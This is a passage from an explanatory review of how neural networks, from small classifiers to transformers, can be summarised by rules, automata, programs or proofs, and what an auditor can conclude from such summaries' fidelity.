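González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, start from a trained network and make it easier for DeepRED to describe. They use two kinds of retraining:

- Pruning removes connections one at a time, starting where they are densest, and retrains the network after each removal. The connection stays out if accuracy falls by no more than 1%.
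- Polarization adds a penalty that pushes the value of each hidden unit towards −1 or 1, so that a single threshold can describe the unit.

They tested this on networks that had learned 20 known logical formulas perfectly. One of the formulas amounts to two rules:

- IF x₁ AND x₃ AND x₅ THEN 1
- IF x₂ AND NOT x₀ AND NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄ AND NOT x₅ THEN 1

DeepRED's layer-by-layer description has 43 conditions for the original network and 16 after polarization and pruning. Substituting the layers into each other and simplifying reduces both descriptions to exactly the two rules above. In the original network, one unit in the first hidden layer stands for "x₁ AND x₃", but two others take four and five conjunctions to describe. After retraining, every first-layer unit in the description stands for a part of the formula with at most two conditions, such as "x₂ AND NOT x₃".

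Pruning alone unexpectedly made the remaining units take on more intermediate values, and descriptions with one threshold per unit became much less accurate. Polarizing the network first prevented this, but fewer connections could then be removed.

Retraining also helped when DeepRED had only part of the data. With a quarter of the input combinations, its rules from pruned networks beat C4.5's on 16 of the 20 formulas, while its rules from the original networks were not significantly better than C4.5's.

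Retraining did not help with parity. DeepRED had succeeded on eight-input XOR with a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand. González and colleagues trained networks of the same shape in the ordinary way and could not reproduce that success. Accuracy on unseen inputs stayed at 50% or below, even after retraining. The earlier result therefore depended on the hand-built structure, which ordinary training did not find.

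### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) enforce sparse connections from the start of training. They train transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to continue Python code. In a transformer, attention heads carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

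They then look for circuits instead of rules. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that can still perform a task when everything else is frozen at its average value. On 20 tasks that each required choosing between two continuations, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same prediction loss.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. This is easy to write as a rule: IF the string opened with a double mark THEN close it with a double mark.

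In another task, the network has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit estimates bracket depth by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Their account of the circuit correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs, which is good evidence for it.

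For a network of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks can improve both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers conclude that training the most capable models this way will be infeasible.

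Small circuits can also be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly reproduced the difference in size, but also tried the search on a nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuit for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten units.

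In a further test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, whereas the full model was right on 81% of those sentences. Drori set the deleted units to zero instead of their average values, and acknowledges that this may have made the circuits less faithful. Still, a circuit's agreement with the full model on one set of inputs is as little evidence of agreement on other inputs as it is for a rule set.

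Most individual weights in sparse models still lack a short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short test for when a given weight matters. They switched the weight off everywhere except where the test applied, and checked whether this recovered most of the performance lost when the weight was off everywhere. On new text, the descriptions passed this check for 15% of the nonzero weights in a model by Gao and colleagues and about 10% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

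### Explaining a network or obtaining good rules

Before changing or replacing a network, researchers have to decide what the rules are for. Zhou argues that they have confused two goals. Those who want to understand how a particular network works should judge the rules by fidelity and ignore accuracy. Those who want an accurate classifier that people can read should do the reverse.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network makes a mistake, because the rules must either repeat the mistake or disagree with the network. Zhou and colleagues had met this problem with an extraction algorithm of their own, which gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with one setting, and the reverse with another. Zhou considers it a disadvantage for rules to be more accurate than the network when the aim is to understand the network.

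Where the network is right, rules that agree with it are also right, so the goals of agreeing with the network and being right can conflict only on its mistakes. If a network is 95% accurate, that is at most 5% of inputs, though those may be the most important ones for an auditor.

For someone who only wants a good classifier, the network is a means to an end. Zhou adds that if another method is more accurate on a given problem, one should use it instead.

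### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should rest on models that people can read directly. She rejects pairing a black box with a separate explanation because "explanations must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

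An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. If both are correlated with race in the data, a surrogate might reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful variables, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her main example is a list from CORELS that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

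- IF age is 18 to 20 AND sex is male THEN arrest
- ELSE IF age is 21 to 23 AND there are 2 or 3 prior offences THEN arrest
- ELSE IF there are more than 3 prior offences THEN arrest
- ELSE no arrest

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes the error rate plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, most forms will contain at least one error.

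This is strong evidence against COMPAS but weaker evidence against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if the company published it. The example doesn't show that three rules can replace a network that predicts clearly better than other models.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that use a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, describes a stricter version, in which whoever deploys a black box must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This could rarely be proved, since failing to find a good short model doesn't show that none exists.

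### Replies to Rudin

Philosophers have mainly argued that an imperfect explanation need not be a bad one. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) points out that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. The ideal gas law, for example, is false of every real gas but helps people understand how gases behave. *Idealization and Explainable AI* similarly treats a surrogate as an idealized representation meant to help people understand the black box.

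This seems right, and it defeats the argument that any difference from the model makes an explanation worthless. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for instance at high pressure, while a surrogate with 90% fidelity usually comes with no guidance about when it fails. Someone denied parole also needs the reason for that decision, and an idealization that works for most prisoners may not give it.

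An explanation can also be completely correct without replacing the model, if it covers only part of the model's behaviour. Thrun proved a short rule that holds for 17.1% of a robot arm's configurations. The rule is never wrong where it applies, but it is not enough to control the arm. Rudin's argument therefore applies much less to proven rules about parts of a model than to simple descriptions of the whole model.

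Neither reply gives a reason to keep a black box when a readable model predicts equally well. The more important disagreement is over how often that happens. The sepsis and HIV networks of Wu and colleagues did better than decision trees of manageable size, which counts against Rudin. She could answer that standard tree programs are a weak baseline, because they choose one condition at a time and can miss much better trees. She also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset. In a project on power failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but reading the models helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

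### Surrogates that lose the network's advantage

People who accept Rudin's advice might still copy a network in the hope of getting a better simple model. TREPAN's trees beat trees learned from the data, but *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that this does not hold for every kind of surrogate. The experiments use networks that predict a number and linear surrogates, which add up the inputs with fixed weights. Eshbaugh measures both fidelity and accuracy by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average.

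On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92. The accuracies were:

| Model | R² on the real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate lost all of the network's advantage and did worse than a linear model that never used the network. Eshbaugh explains that the network's advantage lay in the nonlinear part of its behaviour, which a linear surrogate leaves out. That explains the gap between the surrogate and the network, but not the gap between the two linear models. The two linear fits would have been the same if the network's errors had no linear relation to the inputs, so either the errors had such a relation or the surrogate was poorly fitted. The result comes from only one dataset, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

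Fitting a linear surrogate to a network has little advantage over fitting a linear model directly to the training data. A linear model has no branches for which queries like TREPAN's could supply extra data, and the one fitted directly by least squares already has the lowest squared error of any linear model on the training data.

Fidelity also did not track accuracy on California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range and tested it at both ends. The surrogate's fidelity was roughly 0.65 in both the middle and the top of the range, but its typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle and 0.086 lower at the top. The network itself became much less reliable at high incomes.

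### Where short rules can replace a network

Replacing the network is most realistic for tables with a moderate number of meaningful columns, such as age, prior offences or blood pressure. For a small table, it takes little computation to fit both a network and a good rule learner and compare them on held-out data. The network may still be more accurate, as it was when compared with C4.5 on Craven's 303 heart patients. One then has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability, or try to extract a tree that keeps some of the extra accuracy.

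Hospital records with dozens of measurements every hour are harder, because a short rule has to summarise changes over time. For images, the inputs are pixels, and a rule such as "IF pixel 312 is dark" means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images. She suggests making the networks more interpretable, for example by having them compare an image with known cases, which is a different aim from replacing them with a few rules.

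Networks that generate open-ended text have no realistic replacement. A few rules can choose between two quotation marks, but nobody knows a short rule set that can answer arbitrary questions or write a working program. Rudin's proposed ban would not apply, because it covers only cases where an equally good interpretable model exists. Sparse training keeps the network but is far too expensive at this scale. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

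## Can transformers be summarised by rules or programs?

A language model takes texts of varying length as input, so a list of conditions on a fixed set of inputs doesn't suit it. The description must be able to refer to earlier words, store information about them or count them. Description languages that can do this can also express parity briefly, however many inputs there are.

Researchers first extracted such descriptions from recurrent networks, which store a memory of the input so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Transformers have no single memory of this kind, so they are harder to describe.

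### Automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a sequence of symbols and moves between a fixed number of states, which serve as its memory. It accepts or rejects the sequence depending on the state it ends in. Two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Each 1 switches the state, each 0 leaves it unchanged, and the automaton accepts if it ends in "odd so far".

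Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use an algorithm from 1987 called L*. It learns an automaton from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question:

- Should the automaton accept this sequence?
- Is this proposed automaton right about every sequence? If not, the teacher has to give a counterexample.

L* can find out whether a sequence belongs to the language by having the network classify it. If the network has learned parity, it rejects the empty sequence and accepts "1", so these two must lead to different states. It rejects "0" and "11", like the empty sequence, and accepts "10", like "1". These classifications are enough for L* to propose the two-state automaton.

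The second kind of question is much harder to answer, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the network's possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state. When the two automata disagree about a sequence, the method runs the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, one of its regions is too large and the method splits it. The process ends when the two automata agree, although both could still differ from the network.

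L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, so every state reflects a difference in how the network treats some sequences. The length of ECLAIRE's rule sets, by contrast, was largely due to the extraction method.

The method works very well on networks that have learned a small automaton. Weiss and colleagues trained nine networks to imitate random automata with ten states. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and the ninth had 155. Average agreement with the networks was at least 99.8%, even on sequences of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which cuts the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states for the same networks and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

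Two further experiments show where automata fail. In the first, networks had to recognise whether the brackets in a sequence were balanced. This requires counting the open brackets, and an automaton with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed depth. Each automaton L* produced was right up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata handled eight levels of nesting and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training examples.

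In the second experiment, a network learned to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After three minutes L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what this network had learned. The attempt still exposed mistakes that the test set had missed.

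*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies this approach to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton that gives an output in every state. Queries help for the same reason as in TREPAN. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but L* runs in polynomial time if it can ask both what the network outputs for a given input and whether a proposed automaton matches the network. The second question is generally intractable for a neural network, so the extracted machine is not guaranteed to match it.

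### From a network to Python code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, turn recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes on test data.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, and round any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
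3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Look for the shortest formulas that describe how these labels change with each input.

One network had learned to add two binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current digit of the sum and the carry. If x and y are the next digits of the two numbers, the program amounts to two rules that it applies at every position:

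- The digit of the sum is 1 if an odd number of {x, y, carry} are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least 2 of {x, y, carry} are 1.

This is the method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. The first rule is parity, the second is an M-of-N condition, and the loop applies them to numbers of any length.

MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. It succeeded at computing the parity of all bits so far but failed on the tasks that required finding the most frequent number. The networks for those tasks kept a continuously varying quantity in their hidden state, so there were no separate clusters to label. In other cases the clusters were nearly right, but a few wrong labels made the search for a formula fail.

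Every network in this benchmark had 100% test accuracy, so any correct program has 100% fidelity on the test inputs, even if its author never looked at the network. The variables in a MIPS program come from the network's hidden states, which is better evidence that the program describes the network's own procedure. Michaud and colleagues also used a program verifier to prove that the addition program is correct for all binary numbers, but the proof doesn't cover the network, which might still fail on numbers much longer than those it was tested on.

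In one MIPS example, the second step makes the program much more comprehensible without affecting its fidelity. The network adds up the last five numbers in a list. With the second step, MIPS produces a program that stores the last five numbers and returns a + b + c + d + e. Without it, the program starts with the values 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and contains lines such as "next_b = b − c − d − e + x + 480". The two programs give the same output for every list. Both keep five variables and update each once per number, so they would score as equally simple on a count of variables or lines.

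These networks are tiny, and the first step selects for simplicity. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers for future work.

### What is inside a transformer

A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called a vector. A series of layers then adds information to these vectors. The model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token.

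A transformer has two main kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which scores every earlier token for relevance to the current one. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head passes on a weighted average of information from those tokens. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Researchers usually call its hidden units neurons.

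A rule can refer to a transformer's input tokens, but the vectors in later layers have no obvious meaning. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They treat each direction as an internal feature, which is active if its direction is part of the sum. They usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The sum only approximates the original vector, so describing the vector by its features loses some information even before anyone extracts a rule.

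### Rules for attention

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each rule describes when an attention head activates one of its output features. There are three types:

- A skip-gram rule applies when one feature appears somewhere before another. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely.
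- An absence rule describes an exception. If the city is Montreal, the same pattern doesn't make "English" more likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

Absence rules arise because softmax scales the attention weights to add up to 1. In one example, a feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". But "twitter" attracts even more attention than "://" and slightly suppresses the feature. Suppose that, before scaling, "://" has a weight of 8 and all other tokens together have 2. The head then gives "://" 80% of its attention. If "twitter" appears with a weight of 30, the share of "://" falls to 8 out of 40, or 20%, and the feature may switch off.

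Someone who reads only the texts that activate this feature most strongly would conclude that it recognises web addresses. They would probably miss the exception, because texts with "twitter" aren't among them.

#### Choosing the rules

Every skip-gram rule combines a feature of an earlier token with a feature of the current token. The dictionary for the inputs has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues narrow them down as follows:

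1. Take the 100 earlier-token features that would raise the output feature most if the head attended to them.
2. For each of these, take the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to it. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two effects or by measuring on sample texts how sensitive the output feature is to each pair.
4. Keep the pairs at the top of the list, and predict that the output feature is active if any of them occurs.

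The result is an OR of ANDs, the same form as the plain rule sets of the 1990s, except that its conditions are about internal features.

Friedman and colleagues judge the rules by precision, the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predict. Both measure fidelity to a single feature rather than to the whole model's output. They find that around 100 skip-gram rules per feature describe most features well. The ranking based on sample texts achieves higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers need more rules, and the rules still describe them less well.

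#### How good the rules are

The test is easier than applying the rules to ordinary text. For each feature, the positive examples are the 100 texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples are 100 random texts in which the feature's activation is exactly zero. (An appendix gives 150 of each.) The test leaves out texts that activate the feature weakly, and random texts are seldom similar enough to the positive examples for a rule to confuse the two. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours recall over precision.

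Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative examples also overstates the rules' precision when a feature is rare. Suppose the rules catch 90% of a feature's activations and give a false alarm on 10% of the other texts. With equal numbers of both, their precision is 90%. If the feature is active in only 1% of real texts, the rules make an average of 0.9 correct predictions and 9.9 false alarms per 100 texts, and precision falls to about 8%.

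Skip-gram rules also miss exceptions, where a word suppresses a feature even though the text matches the feature's rule. The paper's figures for how many features have at least one suppressing input range from over a quarter of first-layer features to a majority of all features with skip-gram rules. When Friedman and colleagues added a suppressing word to texts that matched a first-layer rule, the average activation fell, and each extra copy of the word lowered it further. A complete description would therefore also need rules about the absence of certain words.

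A complete set of rules for GPT-2 small would also be extremely long. The model has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues' dictionaries contain 2,048 output features per head. At 100 rules per feature, that makes about 29 million rules, more than the roughly 28 million weights in the model's attention layers. Some features may be redundant or need far fewer rules, but the estimate leaves out the MLP layers, which the researchers do not describe. Beyond the first layer, the rules' conditions also refer to features that need their own rules. Writing all the conditions in terms of tokens would multiply the rules, as in DeepRED.

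These rules can describe a particular feature that someone has a reason to examine. For a first-layer feature, a single rule, such as "If" followed later by "then", can explain most of its strong activations.

### Rules about when a neuron matters

A rule can match a feature's activity even if the feature has no influence on the model's answer. MechaRule, the method introduced in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026), instead searches for neurons that change the answer when switched off, and then for rules that predict when this happens. Its "neurons" are the individual numbers that an MLP layer adds to a token's vector, rather than the layer's hidden units.

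One of their tasks is arithmetic with two whole numbers below 300. The method has four steps:

1. Collect simple statements about the problems, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". Use them to learn rules that separate the problems the model gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Make a shortlist of neurons with a fast but approximate method.
3. Switch off whole groups of neurons by fixing them at their average values. Drop a group if it clearly affects fewer than 20% of the answers. Otherwise split it in half and test both halves, until only single neurons are left.
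4. For each of these neurons, learn a rule that predicts on which problems switching it off turns a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse.

Testing neurons in groups takes far fewer tests than testing them one at a time. If only one of 1,024 neurons matters, repeated halving finds it in about 20 tests. In one comparison on Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, group testing used about 2% as many tests as testing every neuron on the shortlist. It found 120 of the 160 neurons that individual testing found, including all 48 with the strongest effects.

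The table shows the results for arithmetic. A rule counts as good if its predictions correlate with the real effects at 0.70 or higher, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Problems solved | Neurons found | Good rule on held-out problems | Good rule on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 224 |

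On held-out problems, about half of the neurons (241 of 485) have a good rule. Across all the paper's settings, which include a second task, 23% do (399 of 1,749). So for most of the neurons that mattered, the method found no rule that predicted their effect well.

For Qwen2-7B, 114 neurons pass the test on held-out problems, but only 41 pass when the researchers use all the problems both to choose the rules and to score them. This is odd, because rules normally do better on the data used to choose them. The model's high success rate may therefore depend on how the researchers divided the data.

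In a control experiment, Sovrano and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong answers before learning the first set of rules. Across both tasks, the number of neurons with good rules on held-out problems fell from 399 to 124. Sensible starting rules therefore helped find good rules for more neurons, but some neurons got good rules without them.

For every problem that Qwen2-7B solved, switching off at least one of the 135 neurons made the answer wrong. As the researchers point out, this shows that the neurons are necessary for those answers, but not that they are sufficient. A rule for when a neuron matters also doesn't explain how the model arrives at 187.

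A language model may not contain a short procedure to extract. Sovrano and colleagues build on earlier evidence that language models do arithmetic with many narrow heuristics, each of which responds to a certain kind of problem and makes some answers more likely. The small recurrent network examined with MIPS had learned a general method of addition, which two rules described. If a language model instead combines dozens of partial heuristics, a faithful description has to include them all, even though the task has a short solution.

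### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test how well explanations of transformers support proofs about the models' performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

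The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the sequence is 5, 10, 39, 40, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so the model outputs 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four numbers is that small in only about one sequence in 7,000.

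The researchers then wrote 102 different kinds of proof that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They estimated the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
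| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the model. The second uses the fact that if this kind of transformer is right on certain simpler sequences, it must also be right on the sequences that combine them. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third also uses the fact that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, which cuts the work by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

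The guarantee weakens because the model's weights don't fit the simple explanation exactly, and the shorter proofs assume that the discrepancies do as much damage as possible. In reality these errors are small and mostly harmless. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the model separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

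This conflict differs from the one between fidelity and the length of a rule set. The short rule "give the largest number" agrees with the models whenever they are right, so its average fidelity is 99.92%, but proving that it is faithful requires a long computation. Here one can test every possible sequence. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so a short proof would be the only way to get a guarantee about all of them.

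The quality of the explanation also matters, since among proofs of the same length, the guarantees were stronger for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. For reasons like this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations. They mention two research groups that proposed seemingly valid but incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Agreement with the model's outputs may not settle such a dispute, but a proof must account for the weights.

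So far, however, compact proofs exist only for very small models. Gross and colleagues did not include MLP layers, and their proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about the models.

### Can single neurons supply the vocabulary?

Short formulas about a transformer's internal numbers can be as hard to interpret as rules about anonymised credit-card data. *From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue et al., 2025) uses evolutionary search to find compact formulas that classify texts and images. On film reviews, the formulas reach an F-score of about 0.95. But their variables are coordinates of the 768-number vector that a transformer produces for each text, so they don't show which words made a review positive. The search also fits the formulas to the correct labels, so the F-score doesn't measure fidelity.

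For several years, most researchers assumed that a transformer's neurons were also a poor vocabulary for describing it. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For instance, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. This view is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders.

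Several publications in late 2026 argue that neurons are much easier to understand than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its readable building blocks. The essay estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons have concise descriptions that help predict when they are active.

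Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of only at what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics have nothing in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. As a rule, it has one simple conclusion and two unrelated conditions:

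- IF the text is about this password cracker OR about the author of the fourth Gospel THEN "John" is more likely

If these results hold up, they solve part of the vocabulary problem. Rules could refer to the network's own units, which would avoid the information loss of a sparse autoencoder. A short label may still hide exceptions. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of this research is to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. Researchers could miss a neuron's second role if none of the sample texts trigger it.

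A description of a model can be long even if its neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so even a single fact may need many rules. In a model with 35 billion weights, Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token, and prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Even with that reduction, a model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons for one token.

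The number of neurons needed per token also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, tracing a single prediction would take about twenty times as many lines in the largest model as in the smallest.

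Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe whole models. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components and describing how these work together. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning.

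## What can an auditor conclude from a symbolic summary?

Suppose a bank's network decides a million loan applications a year, and an auditor receives a rule set with 95% fidelity. If the test inputs resembled the real applications, the rules and the network will disagree on about 50,000 decisions a year, but the auditor can't tell which ones from the fidelity figure.

A rule set with very high fidelity can still omit the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Suppose the network rejects everyone who works for one particular employer, and one applicant in 1,000 works there. A rule set with no rule about employers can still have 99.9% fidelity.

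This is possible because overall disagreement is an average over groups of inputs, weighted by how common each group is. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured the effect on a small network with two inputs. He picked 50 points where the network gave two classes nearly equal probabilities and fitted a simple surrogate to its output probabilities around each point. The surrogate's probabilities typically differed from the network's by about 23 percentage points over the whole neighbourhoods, and by about 33 points close to the chosen points. Only about 4% of the test inputs lay that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure. Such borderline points are harder to imitate than most, but an auditor may care about them most, because a small difference there changes the decision.

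### What a test without disagreements rules out

An auditor who can query the network can also test the rules on new inputs. This is fairly cheap, because nobody has to know the correct answers. Suppose the rules and the network agree on all of n randomly chosen applications. If they actually disagree on a share p of all applications, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a summary disagrees with the network on a fraction p of cases, the probability that n independent random tests find no disagreement is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. At any higher rate, the tests would have found at least one disagreement with more than 95% probability. If 1,000 tests find no disagreement, an auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about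 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 disagreements in a million decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million tests with no disagreement.

The bound holds only if the rules were final before the test and the test inputs are a random sample from the source the auditor cares about. An auditor who suspects a problem with a particular group should sample from that group, because a random sample of 1,000 applications has a 37% chance of containing nobody who works for the employer in the example.

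Artificial inputs can make a large test misleading. Burger took 250 people from the Adult Income data and generated variations by adding random noise to five variables, including capital gains and losses. About 73% of the variations were physically impossible, for example because they had negative capital gains. Many people in the data have no capital gains or losses, and random noise makes each zero negative half the time. Preserving the correlations between the variables did not help. A clean result on such inputs would be weak evidence about real applicants.

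### Inputs of a new kind

An auditor often wants to know how a model will behave in situations that the test data doesn't cover. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied whether simplified versions of small transformers could predict this. They trained the transformers on sequences of brackets nested up to ten deep and tested whether the transformers closed each bracket with one of the right type.

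The researchers simplified the vectors that the attention head in one of the two layers compares when it scores tokens. They either reduced the vectors to a few dimensions or grouped them into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

A version simplified to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original network on sequences with familiar structures. It often disagreed with the original on sequences with new structures, where the original was still almost always right. An auditor who relied on the simplified version would have expected mistakes that the network doesn't make.

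Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the token with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model closely on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. This error is more dangerous for an auditor, who would miss some of the model's failures by relying on the simplified version.

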